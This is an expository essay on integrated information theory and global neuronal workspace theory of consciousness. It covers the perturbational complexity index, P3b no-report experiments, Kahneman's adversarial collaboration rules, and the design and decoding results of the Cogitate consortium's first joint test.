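Neuroscientists usually say that these areas contain a map of where things are in the outside world. Tononi and Boly agree that such a map is useful, but deny that it explains why space feels extended. People also experience space in dreams, when they are cut off from their surroundings. A system can store the positions of two dots as pairs of numbers and calculate the distance between them without containing anything spread out. Tononi and Boly add that for patients with extensive damage to the grid-like visual cortex, half of space may cease to exist rather than look dark,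 and these patients typically don't notice that anything is wrong.

Tononi and Boly mention a common objection that the whole account is an exercise in geometry and set theory. They reply that it starts from experience, and that mathematicians' ideas about space are themselves grounded in how space feels. This reply explains where the concepts come from, but the match between experience and the grid may still have been easy to obtain. Overlap, inclusion and fusion hold among the regions of anything extended, so it would be surprising if a grid did not show them.

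The same approach has produced a prediction about the experience of time. A melody seems to flow from now into the past, and Tononi and Boly argue that a grid whose connections run in one direction would have a cause-effect structure with that character. They expect to find such grids in brain areas that deal with sequences, especially those for sounds, speech and music. There is no clear evidence of these grids yet, but anatomists could look for them.

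### Whether IIT's explanation supports itself

All of these explanations rely on a step from a property of experience to a requirement on the brain. The philosopher Niccolò Negro has raised a problem with that step, which proponents of IIT describe as an inference to the best explanation. For example, they hold that the best explanation of the unity of experience is a substrate whose causal power does not reduce to that of its parts. So the requirement explains the same unity that serves as their evidence for it.

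Negro compares this to finding a footprint outside a window and concluding that a burglar is around. The footprint is evidence of the burglar, and the burglar explains the footprint. Philosophers call this kind of explanation self-evidencing, and it is legitimate in itself. The reasoning would be viciously circular only if somebody doubted that there was a footprint and the householder cited the burglar to prove it.

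One critic of IIT suggested that people with associative agnosia, who can see objects but fail to recognise them, may not have unified experience. It would be circular for IIT's proponents to reply that these people's experience must be unified because their brains have a high phi. They can avoid the circularity by replying that everyone who reflects on experience properly will find it unified. Negro assesses only whether this reply is circular, not whether it is convincing.

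Negro sees a more serious problem in the competing explanations. The footprint might belong to somebody who came to repair the roof. The householder can rule this out by knowing that nobody has arranged any repairs and that burglaries are common in the area. Proponents of IIT need similar background knowledge to rule out other explanations of the unity of experience. Unity might depend, for instance, on a module that gathers information from many sources and broadcasts it, a proposal close to GNWT. Negro argues that IIT's proponents have not said why their explanation is better than this one. He concludes that nobody can yet tell whether they are right.

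He suggests that IIT's proponents can resolve this by stating their background assumptions. They might assume, for example, that physical things are nothing but causal powers. This would count against the broadcasting proposal as it stands, because its terms are not causal. But someone could restate the proposal in causal terms, and IIT's proponents would then need to argue that causes at the most basic physical level matter more than biological or psychological causes. Other alternatives are already causal, such as the view that a mechanism contributes to consciousness by fusing the causal powers of its parts.

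Tononi and Boly state some of their assumptions, including that to exist is to have causal power. This reduces the number of competing explanations, but a critic who rejects the assumptions has no reason to accept what follows from them. A successful prediction could provide a reason if the competing explanations do not lead to the same prediction.

### The complexity of the brain's response

IIT's best-known practical result is the perturbational complexity index. According to the theory, the substrate of consciousness must have a large repertoire of states and be integrated. Researchers designed the index to measure both properties at once by disturbing the brain and studying its response.

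Researchers hold a magnetic coil against the subject's head and send a pulse that excites a patch of cortex, and electrodes on the scalp record the response. From these recordings they work out which parts of the cortex respond and when, and write the result as a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each place and a column for each moment. A program then compresses the table like a computer file. The harder the table is to compress, the higher the perturbational complexity index.

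If the parts of the cortex do not affect one another, the response stays near the coil, so the table is almost all zeros and compresses easily. If they affect one another but all respond in the same way, as in a slow wave, the rows are nearly identical and the table also compresses easily. A high index requires a cortex whose parts affect one another and respond in different ways.

According to Tononi and Boly, the index has always been high when subjects were conscious, whether awake or dreaming, and low in dreamless sleep and dreamless anaesthesia. People under the anaesthetic ketamine can have vivid dreams while unresponsive, and their index is also high, so the index seems to track experience rather than the ability to respond.

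This is better evidence than the explanation of sleep, because the result could have contradicted the theory. The cortex remains active in slow-wave sleep, so the index might have stayed high.

It is less clear that the index tests phi. Tononi and Boly call it a "crude proxy" for the brain's capacity for integrated information. Calculating phi involves comparing ways of dividing a system, which the index does not do. Phi also belongs to a definite set of units, while the index describes the response of the cortex in general. The index does not locate the main complex, so it can't help decide between the posterior and the prefrontal cortex. Finally, phi depends on how the units would behave in every possible state, while the index depends on the response to pulses delivered in one state.

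A brain that had lost most of its phi would probably have a low index, but so would one that had lost the ability to broadcast. If a pulse can no longer set off a lasting and varied chain of activity, an image of a face probably can't either. GNWT's supporters can therefore accept these results. IIT deserves credit for leading researchers to the measure, but the results mainly support the claim, which many theorists could share, that consciousness needs a cortex whose parts interact without all doing the same thing.

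### Changing the distance between two dots

More unusually, IIT implies that changing the connections within the main complex should change experience, even when the activity of the neurons stays the same. In *Plasticity in the Structure of Visual Space*, Song, Haun and Tononi (2017) tested a version of this on the experience of distance. They reasoned that if sideways connections between neurons in the visual cortex determine how close two places seem, strengthening those connections should make the places seem closer together.

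Thirty people kept their eyes on a central point while two tiny dots flashed together to the right of it, 275 times in two minutes. Researchers had found in cats that this kind of training strengthens connections between the neurons that respond to the two dots. One dot was in the upper half of the visual field and the other in the lower half, because V1 is the only early visual area in which the neurons for the two halves lie side by side.

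Before and after the training, the participants saw a pair of dots on each side of the screen for 200 milliseconds and said which pair had the wider gap. The researchers varied the gap on the untrained side until the two gaps looked equal. Any change in that matching gap after training showed how much the trained side had shrunk or stretched in the participant's experience.

Each person repeated the experiment with seven distances between the training dots, from 3.2 to 5.6 degrees of visual angle. Song and colleagues expected the training to work best at an intermediate distance. If the dots were too close together, they would activate overlapping groups of neurons, and if they were too far apart, there would be few connections to strengthen. As they expected, the perceived distance contracted most at an intermediate separation of 4.4 degrees, which corresponds to about 12 millimetres of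 cortex and is within the reach of the connections in V1.

The best separation varied between people, so the researchers also aligned each participant's results on their own best separation. The average contraction was then 7.2 percent at the best separation, 2.6 percent at separations 0.4 degrees away and 0.8 percent at separations 0.8 degrees away. Picking each person's best separation and then averaging over the same data tends to exaggerate an effect. Without this alignment, the contraction was 3.5 percent at 4.4 degrees and 1.1 percent at separations 1.2 degrees away.

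The training also affected places where no dots had flashed. When the test dots were slightly further out than the training dots, the perceived distance between them shrank by 4.2 or 3.6 percent, depending on how far out they were. Training directly at the wider separations had a smaller effect. This supports the idea that the training changed a link between the two places, not just the neurons at each end.

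Song and colleagues did not observe any change in the connections, because brain scanners are too coarse to show changes that small. They acknowledge that the training may have changed the participants' attention or the signals from their eyes. They argue that neither change would explain why an intermediate distance worked best, and that a change in the signals from the eyes would not explain the contraction between places outside the trained ones.

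Even if they are right about the connections, the experiment tests IIT less directly than it seems to. IIT's distinctive claim is that connections contribute to experience apart from any effect on activity. Tononi and Boly write that the activity triggered by the untrained dots was "presumably unchanged", but nobody recorded it. Stronger connections would normally let each group of neurons affect the other's activity more. If that happened here, any theory in which the brain works out distances from activity in the visual cortex could explain the contraction.

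A newer experiment is better designed to distinguish IIT from its rivals. Each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves it, and the corresponding part of V1 receives no direct signals from that eye. Abbatecola, ’t Hart and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, plan to ask people to judge distances, areas and motion near the blind spot. Their co-authors include Tononi and proponents of two predictive processing theories. IIT implies that perceived space should be distorted there, and perhaps contracted. The predictive processing theories imply little or no distortion, because the brain's internal models should compensate. Earlier studies found little or none, but the new stimuli avoid the edges of the blind spot, where the brain's filling-in could affect the result. *Protocol for measuring the effects of cortical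 scotoma on visual space perception* gives IIT's equivalent prediction for people with damage to the early visual cortex, which is that space should be distorted even beyond the region where they are blind.

IIT also makes some predictions that hardly any rival would make. Tononi and Boly predict that if surgeons gradually weakened the connections between the two halves of a person's brain, at some point a tiny further change would suddenly split one consciousness into two. Confirming this would be impressive, but nobody can perform the experiment on a volunteer.

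### Seen and unseen stimuli

The evidence for GNWT comes mostly from comparing brain activity when people see a stimulus with brain activity when they miss it. Some researchers make the image so faint that people notice it only some of the time. Others use masking, in which a second image shown shortly after the first can prevent people from seeing it. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a review of recordings made inside the human skull, notes that the field has moved towards designs that use the same stimulus in both conditions. Any difference in brain activity then cannot come from a difference in the image.

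Masking allows a sharper test of GNWT than comparing seen and unseen trials. If ignition is all or nothing, the relevant brain activity should be weak when the delay between the image and the mask is short, then jump at the delay where people start to see the image. It should not rise gradually as the delay lengthens.

*Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness* (2007) found that the P3, a late positive voltage on the scalp, behaved in this way. Its size followed the same S-shaped curve as the proportion of trials on which people saw the image, and differed between seen and unseen trials when the delay was the same. The researchers estimated that the wave came from a network of frontal, parietal and temporal areas on both sides of the brain, which became active suddenly about 270 milliseconds after the image appeared.

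The relevant part of this wave, usually called the P3b, appears over the top and back of the head roughly 300 to 500 milliseconds after a stimulus. *Towards a bridge between intracerebral and surface EEG signatures of conscious report* describes an interpretation that fits GNWT well, in which the P3b reflects the widespread silencing of neurons that do not code for the conscious content.

A gradual increase in late activity with the delay would have counted against GNWT, so this result was a success for the theory. But recurrent processing theory can explain it too. In the same study, activity towards the back of the brain had already begun to diverge between 140 and 270 milliseconds, also nonlinearly. A supporter of recurrent processing theory could say that the experience arises at this earlier stage and that the frontal activity results from it.

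The comparison also has a built-in weakness because, as *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* points out, seen and unseen trials differ in more than experience. People may have been more alert or attentive just before the trials on which they saw the image. After seeing it, they also do things they can't do with an image they missed, such as categorising it, remembering it and preparing to report it. Any of these differences could produce a late wave.

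### The P3b without a report

The obvious remedy is to let people see the image without having to report it. Cohen, Dembski and colleagues (2024), in *Neural signatures of visual awareness independent of postperceptual processing*, combined this with the masking method. They showed a face for about 8 milliseconds and followed it with masks after 17, 33, 50, 67 or 83 milliseconds. When asked to report, participants said after each trial whether they had seen a face. They never saw it at the two shortest delays, always saw it at the two longest, and saw it about half the time at the middle one.

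In the other half of the experiment, participants pressed a button whenever they saw a green ring and ignored the faces. The researchers looked for a brain signal that jumped at the same delay as the earlier reports had. They chose the time windows and electrodes using 15 people, then tested those choices on 25 others.

The P3b appeared only when people had to report the faces. The same was true of a late, sustained pattern of activity that decoders can detect and that GNWT's supporters had also linked to consciousness. An early wave, the P1, increased steadily with the delay in both conditions, so it followed the strength of the stimulus. A different wave, the N2, over the front and middle of the head at about 250 to 300 milliseconds, matched the pattern of people's reports even when they were not reporting.

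This result counts against the P3b only if people still saw the faces when they did not have to report them. *Neural Correlates of Conscious Motion Perception* raises this doubt about earlier work, in which participants answered questions about irrelevant stimuli only at the end of a block of 600 trials, relying on memories several minutes old.

Other experiments make the objection less worrying. In an earlier experiment in the same laboratory, people counted green circles while line drawings of animals and objects appeared between masks. In a surprise test afterwards, they recognised 86 percent of the drawings that the masks had left visible, but claimed to recognise about 4 percent of the hidden drawings and 3 percent of drawings that had never appeared. The visible drawings had produced no P3b during the counting task. When the participants later had to report what they saw, visible drawings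 produced a P3b of about 8 microvolts and hidden ones produced almost nothing. The memory test is not conclusive, because each drawing appeared many times and a person could recognise one after noticing it only once.

In *P3b Does Not Reflect Perceived Contrasts*, Chen, Cheng and Hsieh (2022) asked whether people see stimuli less clearly when they do not have to report them. In their first experiment, participants did see them less clearly. In their second, degrading the experience did not affect the size of the P3b. So seeing the stimuli less clearly probably does not explain why the P3b disappears when people do not report.

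Researchers also have the opposite worry, which they call the "bored monkey problem". People with little to do may silently name the faces or think about them without being asked, so some of the signals that survive without a report could have nothing to do with experience. But this can't explain why the P3b disappears without a report, because extra thinking should have made the wave more likely to appear.

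A 2026 review, *New evidence and challenges in ERP and MEG correlates of consciousness*, covers 53 studies published since 2020 and reaches a similar conclusion about the late wave, which it attributes partly to many processes other than consciousness. It favors an earlier signal, the visual awareness negativity, which appears over the back of the head around 200 milliseconds. Some researchers had suggested that this signal accompanies the experience of simple features, and the P3b that of whole objects or meanings. *Distinct electrophysiological correlates of low- and high-level visual consciousness* contradicts this division. When the effects of reporting were reduced, negative voltages over the back of the head distinguished simple from high-level percepts.

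Researchers agree more about the P3b than about what should replace it. Cohen and colleagues found that the visual awareness negativity did not clearly jump at the delay where people began to see the faces. They conclude that the processes tied to awareness occur earlier than GNWT implies but later than implied by theories based on sensory areas, such as IIT.

GNWT can do without the P3b, which was only a sign of ignition and not central to the theory. A defender could propose that the N2 is the real sign, since it appears over the front half of the head as well as the middle and begins at about the time when the 2007 study detected the sudden activation of a wide network. But this would be an adjustment to fit a known result. The N2 would count as a success for GNWT only if it passed a test whose outcome nobody knew when the prediction was made.

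## How an adversarial collaboration works

Consciousness researchers often decide what a result means for a theory after seeing it, as a defender of GNWT might do with the N2. Yaron, Melloni and colleagues (2021) measured how often this happens in *The Consciousness Theories Studies (ConTraSt) database*. They collected 412 experiments from 365 papers published between 2001 and 2019. In each, the researchers had related their findings to GNWT, IIT, recurrent processing theory or higher-order theories.

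In 35 percent of the experiments, the researchers set out to test a theory's prediction. In 41 percent, they brought in a theory only afterwards, to interpret their findings. In the other 24 percent, they mentioned a theory at the start but stated no clear hypothesis about it. Few experiments tested more than one theory. In a separate survey of the literature, *Comparing theories of consciousness*, Del Pin, Skóra and colleagues (2021) also found that most publications dealt with a single theory.

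Researchers interpreted only 62 of the 412 experiments, or 15 percent, as a challenge to any of the four theories. Challenges were more common when researchers had set out to test a prediction, but even then the findings tended to support the theory being tested. Researchers who tested GNWT and found support for it placed the brain activity linked to consciousness at an average of 340 milliseconds after the stimulus. Those who did the same for recurrent processing theory placed it at 228 milliseconds, and both figures are close to what the respective theories imply.

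Yaron and colleagues then trained a program to predict, from an experiment's methods alone, which theory its findings supported. It was right 80 percent of the time, but a program using only how often each theory was supported would have been right 68 percent of the time. The most useful predictor was whether the experiment concerned the level of consciousness or its contents. Of the experiments that supported IIT, 79 percent concerned the level, for example by comparing waking with sleep, while 73 percent of those that supported GNWT concerned the contents. When Yaron and colleagues looked at the two kinds of experiment separately, the methods predicted the supported theory little better than chance.

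The data from Yaron and colleagues support the conclusion that proponents of IIT and GNWT have mostly studied different questions, so evidence for one theory could accumulate without challenging the other. This is weaker than the claim in Tel Aviv University's press release that researchers' choices of method had determined their results (Medical Xpress, *The nature of consciousness experiments found to largely determine their results*, 2022). Yaron and colleagues also accepted every paper's interpretation of its own findings, so they cannot say how many of those interpretations were wrong.

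Scientists have little reason to change this on their own. "We are not incentivized to kill our own ideas," the neuroscientist Lucia Melloni told Zimmer (2025) of *The New York Times*. An adversarial collaboration is meant to get around the problem by having rivals design the test together.

### Kahneman's rules

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman gave the method its name and its best-known rules. He wanted an alternative to the usual exchange of critiques and replies, which he called "angry science". Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) used the method in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* to study a dispute about Linda, a fictional woman who studied philosophy and cares about social justice. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found that people think Linda is more likely to be both a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. This cannot be right, because every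 feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

Ralph Hertwig suspected that the word "and" partly caused the error. Someone who says "we invited friends and colleagues" means everyone in either group. If people read "bank tellers and feminists" the same way, they could sensibly give a higher number for it than for bank tellers alone. Hertwig proposed the wording "bank tellers and are feminists", which rules out this reading, and predicted that the error would disappear. Kahneman predicted that it would remain. Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter and collected the data.

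Different groups of students estimated how many of 100 people like Linda would fit each description. In the first experiment, everyone also judged one unrelated category, high school teachers. Hertwig then proposed an experiment with no unrelated category, and Kahneman proposed one with five, which the students had to rank before giving their estimates.

| Average estimate out of 100 | "Bank tellers" | "Bank tellers and feminists" | "Bank tellers and are feminists" |
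|---|---|---|---|
| One unrelated category | 25 | 40 | 40 |
| No unrelated category | 21 | 30 | 22 |
| Five unrelated categories | 14 | 26 | 23 |

Kahneman's prediction held in the first and last experiments and Hertwig's in the middle one. None of the three researchers had expected the unrelated categories to matter. Hertwig accepted that the ambiguity of "and" was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman accepted that people avoid the error under some conditions. They still disagreed about why, and each wrote his own interpretation for the joint paper.

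Mellers and colleagues drew eight rules from the experience:

- Before attacking a rival's paper, consider proposing a joint study, with a trusted colleague as arbiter if the disagreement runs deep.
- Design the first study together. Each side looks for results that would change its mind at least a little, and says in advance how it would interpret results it does not expect. The arbiter writes this down.
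- If the rivals disagree about unpublished data, include a repeat of that work in the first study.
- Accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and let each side propose one more.
- Publish a single paper with everyone as an author. If the rivals still disagree, each side writes a separate discussion of a fixed length.
- Give the arbiter control of the data, and the right to publish with one side if the other drops out.
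- Work quickly and to deadlines, since delay tends to cause quarrels.
- Let the arbiter have the casting vote on where to publish.

Kahneman and his colleagues believed that the method was new. A few months later, they apologised in *Erratum* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) after the psychologist Edwin Locke told them that he had run a similar project in 1988 with two researchers who disagreed about goal-setting.

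### Agreeing on a test

In March 2018 a small group of researchers met in Seattle to plan an adversarial collaboration on consciousness, which became the Cogitate Consortium. Melloni led it with Liad Mudrik and Michael Pitts, who had both worked with her on the review of 412 experiments. The three did the job that Kahneman's rules give to the arbiter, and Kahneman advised the project. The adversaries were Dehaene for GNWT, and Tononi, Koch and Melanie Boly for IIT.

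The consortium first had to choose the theories. Ferrante and colleagues explain that IIT and GNWT are prominent in the field. Prominence alone would not have singled out IIT, since Yaron and colleagues found 224 experiments that discussed GNWT, 140 that discussed recurrent processing theory and 101 that discussed IIT. But IIT was a good opponent for GNWT because the two theories disagree about both where and when the brain activity behind an experience should occur.

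The next task was to find predictions that conflict. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023), in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, list five points on which the theories disagree: which brain areas are involved in experience, which areas carry information about its contents, how long the activity lasts, which areas synchronize their activity, and what makes a person miss an image. According to GNWT, people can miss an image because the workspace is busy with something else, so high activity in the prefrontal cortex just before the image appears should make them less likely to see it. According to IIT, seeing the image depends on the state of the posterior cortex, and people should be more likely to see it when neurons there are already excitable.

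The group designed two experiments to cover these points. In one, volunteers look at images that nobody could miss. In the other, they play a video game while images appear in the background, and they notice only some of the images. The group piloted both designs on more than 250 people.

Mudrik, quoted in the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *COGITATE* (2025), says that this stage was useful before anyone had collected data, because the theorists had to name specific brain areas rather than just the front and the back of the brain. Committing to specific predictions also makes it harder for proponents to change them later. Yaron and colleagues note that GNWT's proponents once treated the P300 (another name for the P3) as a clear marker of consciousness and later became more hesitant. Proponents of IIT once suggested that frontal areas could help to generate conscious perception, and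 now say otherwise. Because of such changes, the same result may support a theory at one time and count against it later.

The consortium and the theorists then agreed on what each possible result would mean. A theory could pass a test, fail it, or be "challenged" by a negative result that might be due to the limits of the method. They weighted each prediction by how central it was to the theory and how reliably the instruments could measure the effect. They also planned to use Bayesian statistics alongside ordinary significance tests. A prediction often fails because an expected effect is absent, and a significance test can show that an effect is present but cannot support the claim that it is absent.

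### Preregistration and the tuning data

The researchers put the design and the predictions on record before they collected any data. They left the details of the analysis open because nobody yet knew which methods would work best on these recordings. This is risky because researchers can clean and analyse a brain recording in many reasonable ways, and if they try enough of them, they will probably find the pattern they are looking for, even in noise.

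To address this, the researchers divided the data. They compared methods of analysis on one part, added the best ones to the preregistration, and then ran those on the rest. A pattern that came from noise in the first part would be unlikely to appear again in the second. They had planned to split the data in half, but used a third to choose the methods and two thirds for the test.

The consortium recorded brain activity in three ways. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow and shows fairly precisely where activity occurs, but it is slow. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures magnetic fields outside the head and is fast but less precise about location. Electrodes inside the skull are both fast and precise, but only patients with severe epilepsy have them, and surgeons place them where the treatment requires.

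The final MEG sample included 32 people for tuning and 65 for the test, and the fMRI sample included 35 and 73. The researchers did not divide the electrode data, because patients with implanted electrodes are rare and the Covid-19 pandemic had made recruitment harder. The electrode results therefore lack the protection of a separate test sample, although they provide the most detailed evidence about timing.

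The samples were large for the field. Melloni and colleagues planned for 50 people in each laboratory for fMRI and MEG, where 20 is common, and 25 patients in each electrode sample, where 10 is common. They meant to collect every kind of data in at least two laboratories, so that a peculiarity of one scanner or team could not decide the outcome. They recruited more people than planned for fMRI and MEG, but only 34 of the intended 50 patients with electrodes. They also kept three patients whose task performance fell slightly short of the preregistered standard. Ferrante and colleagues list this as a departure from the plan, and the preregistration lets readers see what changed and judge whether it matters.

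### Keeping the theorists away from the data

Ferrante and colleagues write that they kept the theories' proponents out of data collection and analysis. They did this so that no proponent could make small decisions, such as which noisy recordings to discard, in a way that happened to help a theory.

The separation was not complete. The consortium's website, ARC-COGITATE, lists the University of Wisconsin, where Tononi works, among the sites that recorded from patients with electrodes. The *Nature* paper's list of contributions names Boly as one of the scientists in charge there. Boly and Theofanis Panagiotaropoulos, who both helped write the adversaries' responses to the results, were also among the four experts who advised on methods.

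This probably did little harm. Researchers at other institutions carried out the main analyses of the electrode data, and the preregistered criteria applied to all sites. The consortium has released the full dataset from the first experiment, so sceptics can repeat the analyses without the Wisconsin patients. Still, the term "theory-neutral" fits the people who ran the project better than some of the others who took part.

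Following Kahneman's advice, the consortium included three separate discussions of the results in the *Nature* paper. In the first, the neutral researchers say which preregistered predictions failed. In the other two, the proponents of each theory give their own interpretations. Ferrante and colleagues offer no overall verdict and ask readers to weigh the evidence themselves.

### Time and money

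The Templeton World Charity Foundation paid for the project with a grant that ran from September 2019 to August 2024. The project was the first of five such collaborations on consciousness that the foundation has funded. The stated hope in the foundation's grant description, *Accelerating Research on Consciousness*, was for "decisive" evidence in favour of one theory and against the other. Melloni and colleagues were more cautious, warning in their protocol that the experiments might not give an unambiguous answer.

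Kahneman's advice to work quickly is hard to follow in a collaboration on this scale. The pandemic closed laboratories in early 2020, and Zimmer reports that scanning started late that year. The consortium presented the results of the first experiment in New York in June 2023 and submitted the paper to *Nature* at about the same time. The paper appeared on 30 April 2025, after several rounds of review and seven years after the meeting in Seattle.

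### Predictions that a theorist can afford to lose

Because the theorists have to approve the test, they may agree only to predictions whose failure would do little harm to their theories. The Cogitate experiments tested the theories' implementations rather than their core claims. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025), calls this a pity but accepts it as necessary for comparing the theories at all. He thinks it was clear before the experiment began that it would neither refute either theory nor produce a winner.

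Like other theories, GNWT and IIT can survive a failed prediction. According to the Duhem-Quine thesis, nobody can test a theory in isolation, because a prediction always depends on further assumptions, such as those about the instruments, and a defender can blame one of these instead. In 1846, for example, astronomers discovered a new planet, Neptune, which explained an irregularity in the orbit of Uranus without their having to give up Newton's laws. It can therefore be reasonable to keep a theory after a failed prediction, but it is hard to tell a good excuse from a bad one.

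An adversarial collaboration makes failed predictions harder to explain away. The consortium showed people large, clear images so that nobody could attribute a failure to a faint signal, and it used three recording methods so that nobody could easily blame the instrument. The theorists had approved these choices in advance, so a theorist who later calls the test unsuitable has to explain why it seemed suitable before the results came in.

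An adversarial collaboration doesn't force a theorist to risk a core claim. In Kahneman's procedure, each side is supposed to look for results that would change its mind. The Cogitate theorists agreed on what would count as a failed prediction, which is a weaker commitment because a theory can survive a failed prediction.

### Two theories out of many

Another objection is that two theories are a small sample. Bayne (2025), in *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown*, recalls that his 2022 review with Seth listed 22 theories, even though it covered only those rooted in the biology of the brain. Even a clear win for GNWT over IIT would have shown only that GNWT was the better of the two. Testing every pair of the 22 theories would take 231 collaborations, and the first took seven years.

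A single experiment can bear on more theories than this arithmetic suggests, because theories share predictions. If several theories imply that the prefrontal cortex contains the details of what a person sees, and it does not, the result counts against all of them. The same overlap means that a confirmed prediction gives less support to any one theory. The psychologist Joel Snyder told Zimmer that other theories could have generated each team's predictions, and that the experiment was therefore not a precise test of IIT or GNWT.

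More collaborations would help. *Grant pits major theories of consciousness against each other* (University of Amsterdam, 2022) describes one, led by Cyriel Pennartz and Umberto Olcese, that compares IIT with two predictive processing theories. Mudrik hopes the combined data from all the projects will let researchers weigh the theories better. This will be easier if the projects use similar tasks and criteria. Otherwise each theory could end up with its own kind of evidence, a larger version of the problem Yaron and colleagues described.

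### Whether anyone changes their mind

Oscar Ferrante said on a podcast from The Transmitter (2025) that people rarely, if ever, change their minds even after an adversarial collaboration, and that the project's aim was not to change the minds of Dehaene or the IIT side. He expects the project to mainly influence doctoral students who start new work from its findings.

Seth reports Kahneman's answer that the adversaries do not need to change their minds, because the rest of us might. A student choosing a topic has much less to lose by rejecting a theory than a researcher who has spent thirty years on it. In 2001, Mellers and colleagues had already set a modest standard, by which a collaboration succeeds if it produces surprising results, useful discussion and new hypotheses to test. Theirs did so without bringing Kahneman and Hertwig to agree.

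This answer depends on onlookers accepting that the test was fair, and some did not. Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist with his own theory, reviewed the Cogitate paper for *Nature* and complained that the consortium had not specified carefully enough where in the brain it would test each prediction. Mudrik, however, counts the list of specific areas among the project's achievements. After the paper came out, Lau told Zimmer that, as far as he could tell from recent discussions, the challenges had had no effect on the theories.

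## The first joint test of integrated information theory and global neuronal workspace theory

The challenges that Lau played down came from a fairly simple experiment. Ferrante and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 256 people while they looked at clearly visible pictures. The researchers tested each theory's predictions about which brain regions carry the content of an experience, how long the activity behind it lasts, and which areas synchronise during it.

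The protocol listed two further disagreements. One was about which brain areas are involved in experience, and the consortium treated a general map of those areas as a non-critical analysis. The other was about why people sometimes miss an image. The consortium left that question to the second experiment because participants in this one saw every image.

### What the participants saw and did

Each picture appeared alone in the middle of the screen, in shades of grey, for 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds. It showed a face, an object, a letter or a false font (a meaningless symbol). Each category had 20 members, each shown from the front or turned 30 degrees to the left or right.

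At the start of each block, participants memorised two targets. In some blocks these were a particular face and a particular object, and in others a letter and a false font. Participants pressed a button whenever either target appeared, whichever way it was turned. Each block lasted about two minutes, according to the COGITATE Consortium's *Overview of COGITATE*.

When participants were looking for a face and an object, they had to check every face and object but could ignore the letters and false fonts. The researchers could therefore compare the brain's response to faces when faces mattered to the task with its response when they did not. This comparison is important because the experiments on the P3b showed that some of the activity that accompanies seeing a picture depends on having to report it. The orientation and duration of the pictures never mattered to the task.

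On average, participants caught about 97 percent of the targets and pressed the button by mistake for about 1.5 percent of the other pictures. The patients with electrodes in their brains did slightly worse, at 94 and 4 percent.

These figures show that people saw the pictures they were looking for, but not that they were conscious of the rest. To check this, the researchers gave 39 other people a shorter version of the task, followed by a surprise memory test. They remembered objects and letters equally well whether or not these had been relevant, but remembered faces and false fonts less well when these had been irrelevant. Ferrante and colleagues conclude that people were conscious of the irrelevant pictures too. That is reasonable, since each picture was large and appeared alone for at least half a second. People may have remembered the irrelevant faces less well because they paid less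 attention to them.

### The three kinds of recording

Of the 256 participants, 120 had fMRI scans, which locate brain activity precisely but are slow, and 102 had MEG recordings, which are fast but less precise. The other 34 were patients with implanted electrodes, which are fast and precise. The results below come from the fMRI and MEG data that the researchers had set aside for the test, and from up to 32 of the patients. Most of the electrode analyses used high gamma activity, voltage changes at 70 to 150 cycles per second that closely follow the firing of nearby neurons.

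### Decoding what people saw

GNWT's proponents expected that a decoder could identify whatever a person is experiencing from activity in the prefrontal cortex, since the workspace should be broadcasting it. IIT's proponents expected decoding to work best from the posterior cortex, and expected adding prefrontal recordings not to improve it.

The parties agreed that a theory would pass if, from its favoured regions, a decoder could identify both the category of the picture (such as face or object) for at least one pair of categories and its orientation for at least one category. If the decoder could identify only one, the theory would fail. Ferrante and colleagues included orientation because someone who sees a face also sees which way it is turned, and a theory should account for the whole experience.

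Both theories imply that the information should be present whether or not the picture matters to the task. The researchers therefore trained a decoder to tell faces from objects on trials where both were irrelevant to the task, tested it on trials where both were relevant, and then did the reverse. A decoder that had learned to detect signs of the task instead of the picture would have failed this test.

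The electrodes were in different places in different patients, so the researchers pooled those from 29 patients and treated them as if they came from a single brain. This gave them 583 posterior and 576 prefrontal electrodes.

| What the decoder had to identify | Posterior regions | Prefrontal regions | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face or object, electrodes | Over 95% | About 70% | 50% |
| Face or object, fMRI | About 75% | About 60% | 50% |
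| Orientation of a face, electrodes | About 95% | No better than chance | 33% |
| Orientation of a face, MEG | About 75% | 35% | 33% |
| Orientation of a face, fMRI | About 45% | No better than chance | 33% |

For the orientation results from electrodes and MEG, the researchers averaged groups of trials to reduce noise, so those percentages are not comparable with single-trial percentages.

Both theories passed the test for category. In the prefrontal cortex, the decoder worked only from roughly 0.2 to 0.4 seconds after the picture appeared. In the posterior cortex, it worked for about as long as the picture was on the screen. The fMRI results showed that the prefrontal category information was in the middle and inferior frontal regions, on the outer side of the frontal lobe.

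Orientation was harder to find in the prefrontal cortex. When a decoder fails, the information may be absent, or the recordings may be too noisy to reveal it. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers used Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. For the prefrontal electrodes, the data were 5 to 9 times more probable if there was no information about orientation than if there was. With fMRI, 34 to 55 percent of the small blocks of prefrontal tissue showed evidence that the information was absent, 1 to 9 percent showed evidence that it was present, and the rest were inconclusive.

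MEG was the exception, since prefrontal decoding of face orientation was slightly better than chance. But magnetic signals from the back of the head can leak into the estimate of activity at the front. Ferrante and colleagues checked for this in the decoding of faces and objects. Decoding was best at the back of the brain and grew steadily worse towards the front, with a similar time course throughout, as leakage would produce. However, prefrontal activity peaked about a tenth of a second later than posterior activity, which leakage would not explain.

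Because of this uncertainty, the consortium classed the orientation result as inconclusive and this prediction of GNWT as partly supported. The researchers also found no information in the prefrontal cortex about which particular picture a person saw, such as which face. They ask whether the prefrontal cortex broadcasts everything a person experiences or only some of it, such as abstract categories.

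Failing to decode information from a region does not by itself establish that the information is missing there. The decoder could not identify the orientation of objects even from the posterior cortex, although participants could presumably see which way an object was turned. Objects differ so much in shape that turning them all to the left may not produce a common pattern in the brain. The failure to decode orientation from the prefrontal cortex is more convincing because the same methods did identify the orientation of faces, letters and false fonts from the posterior cortex.

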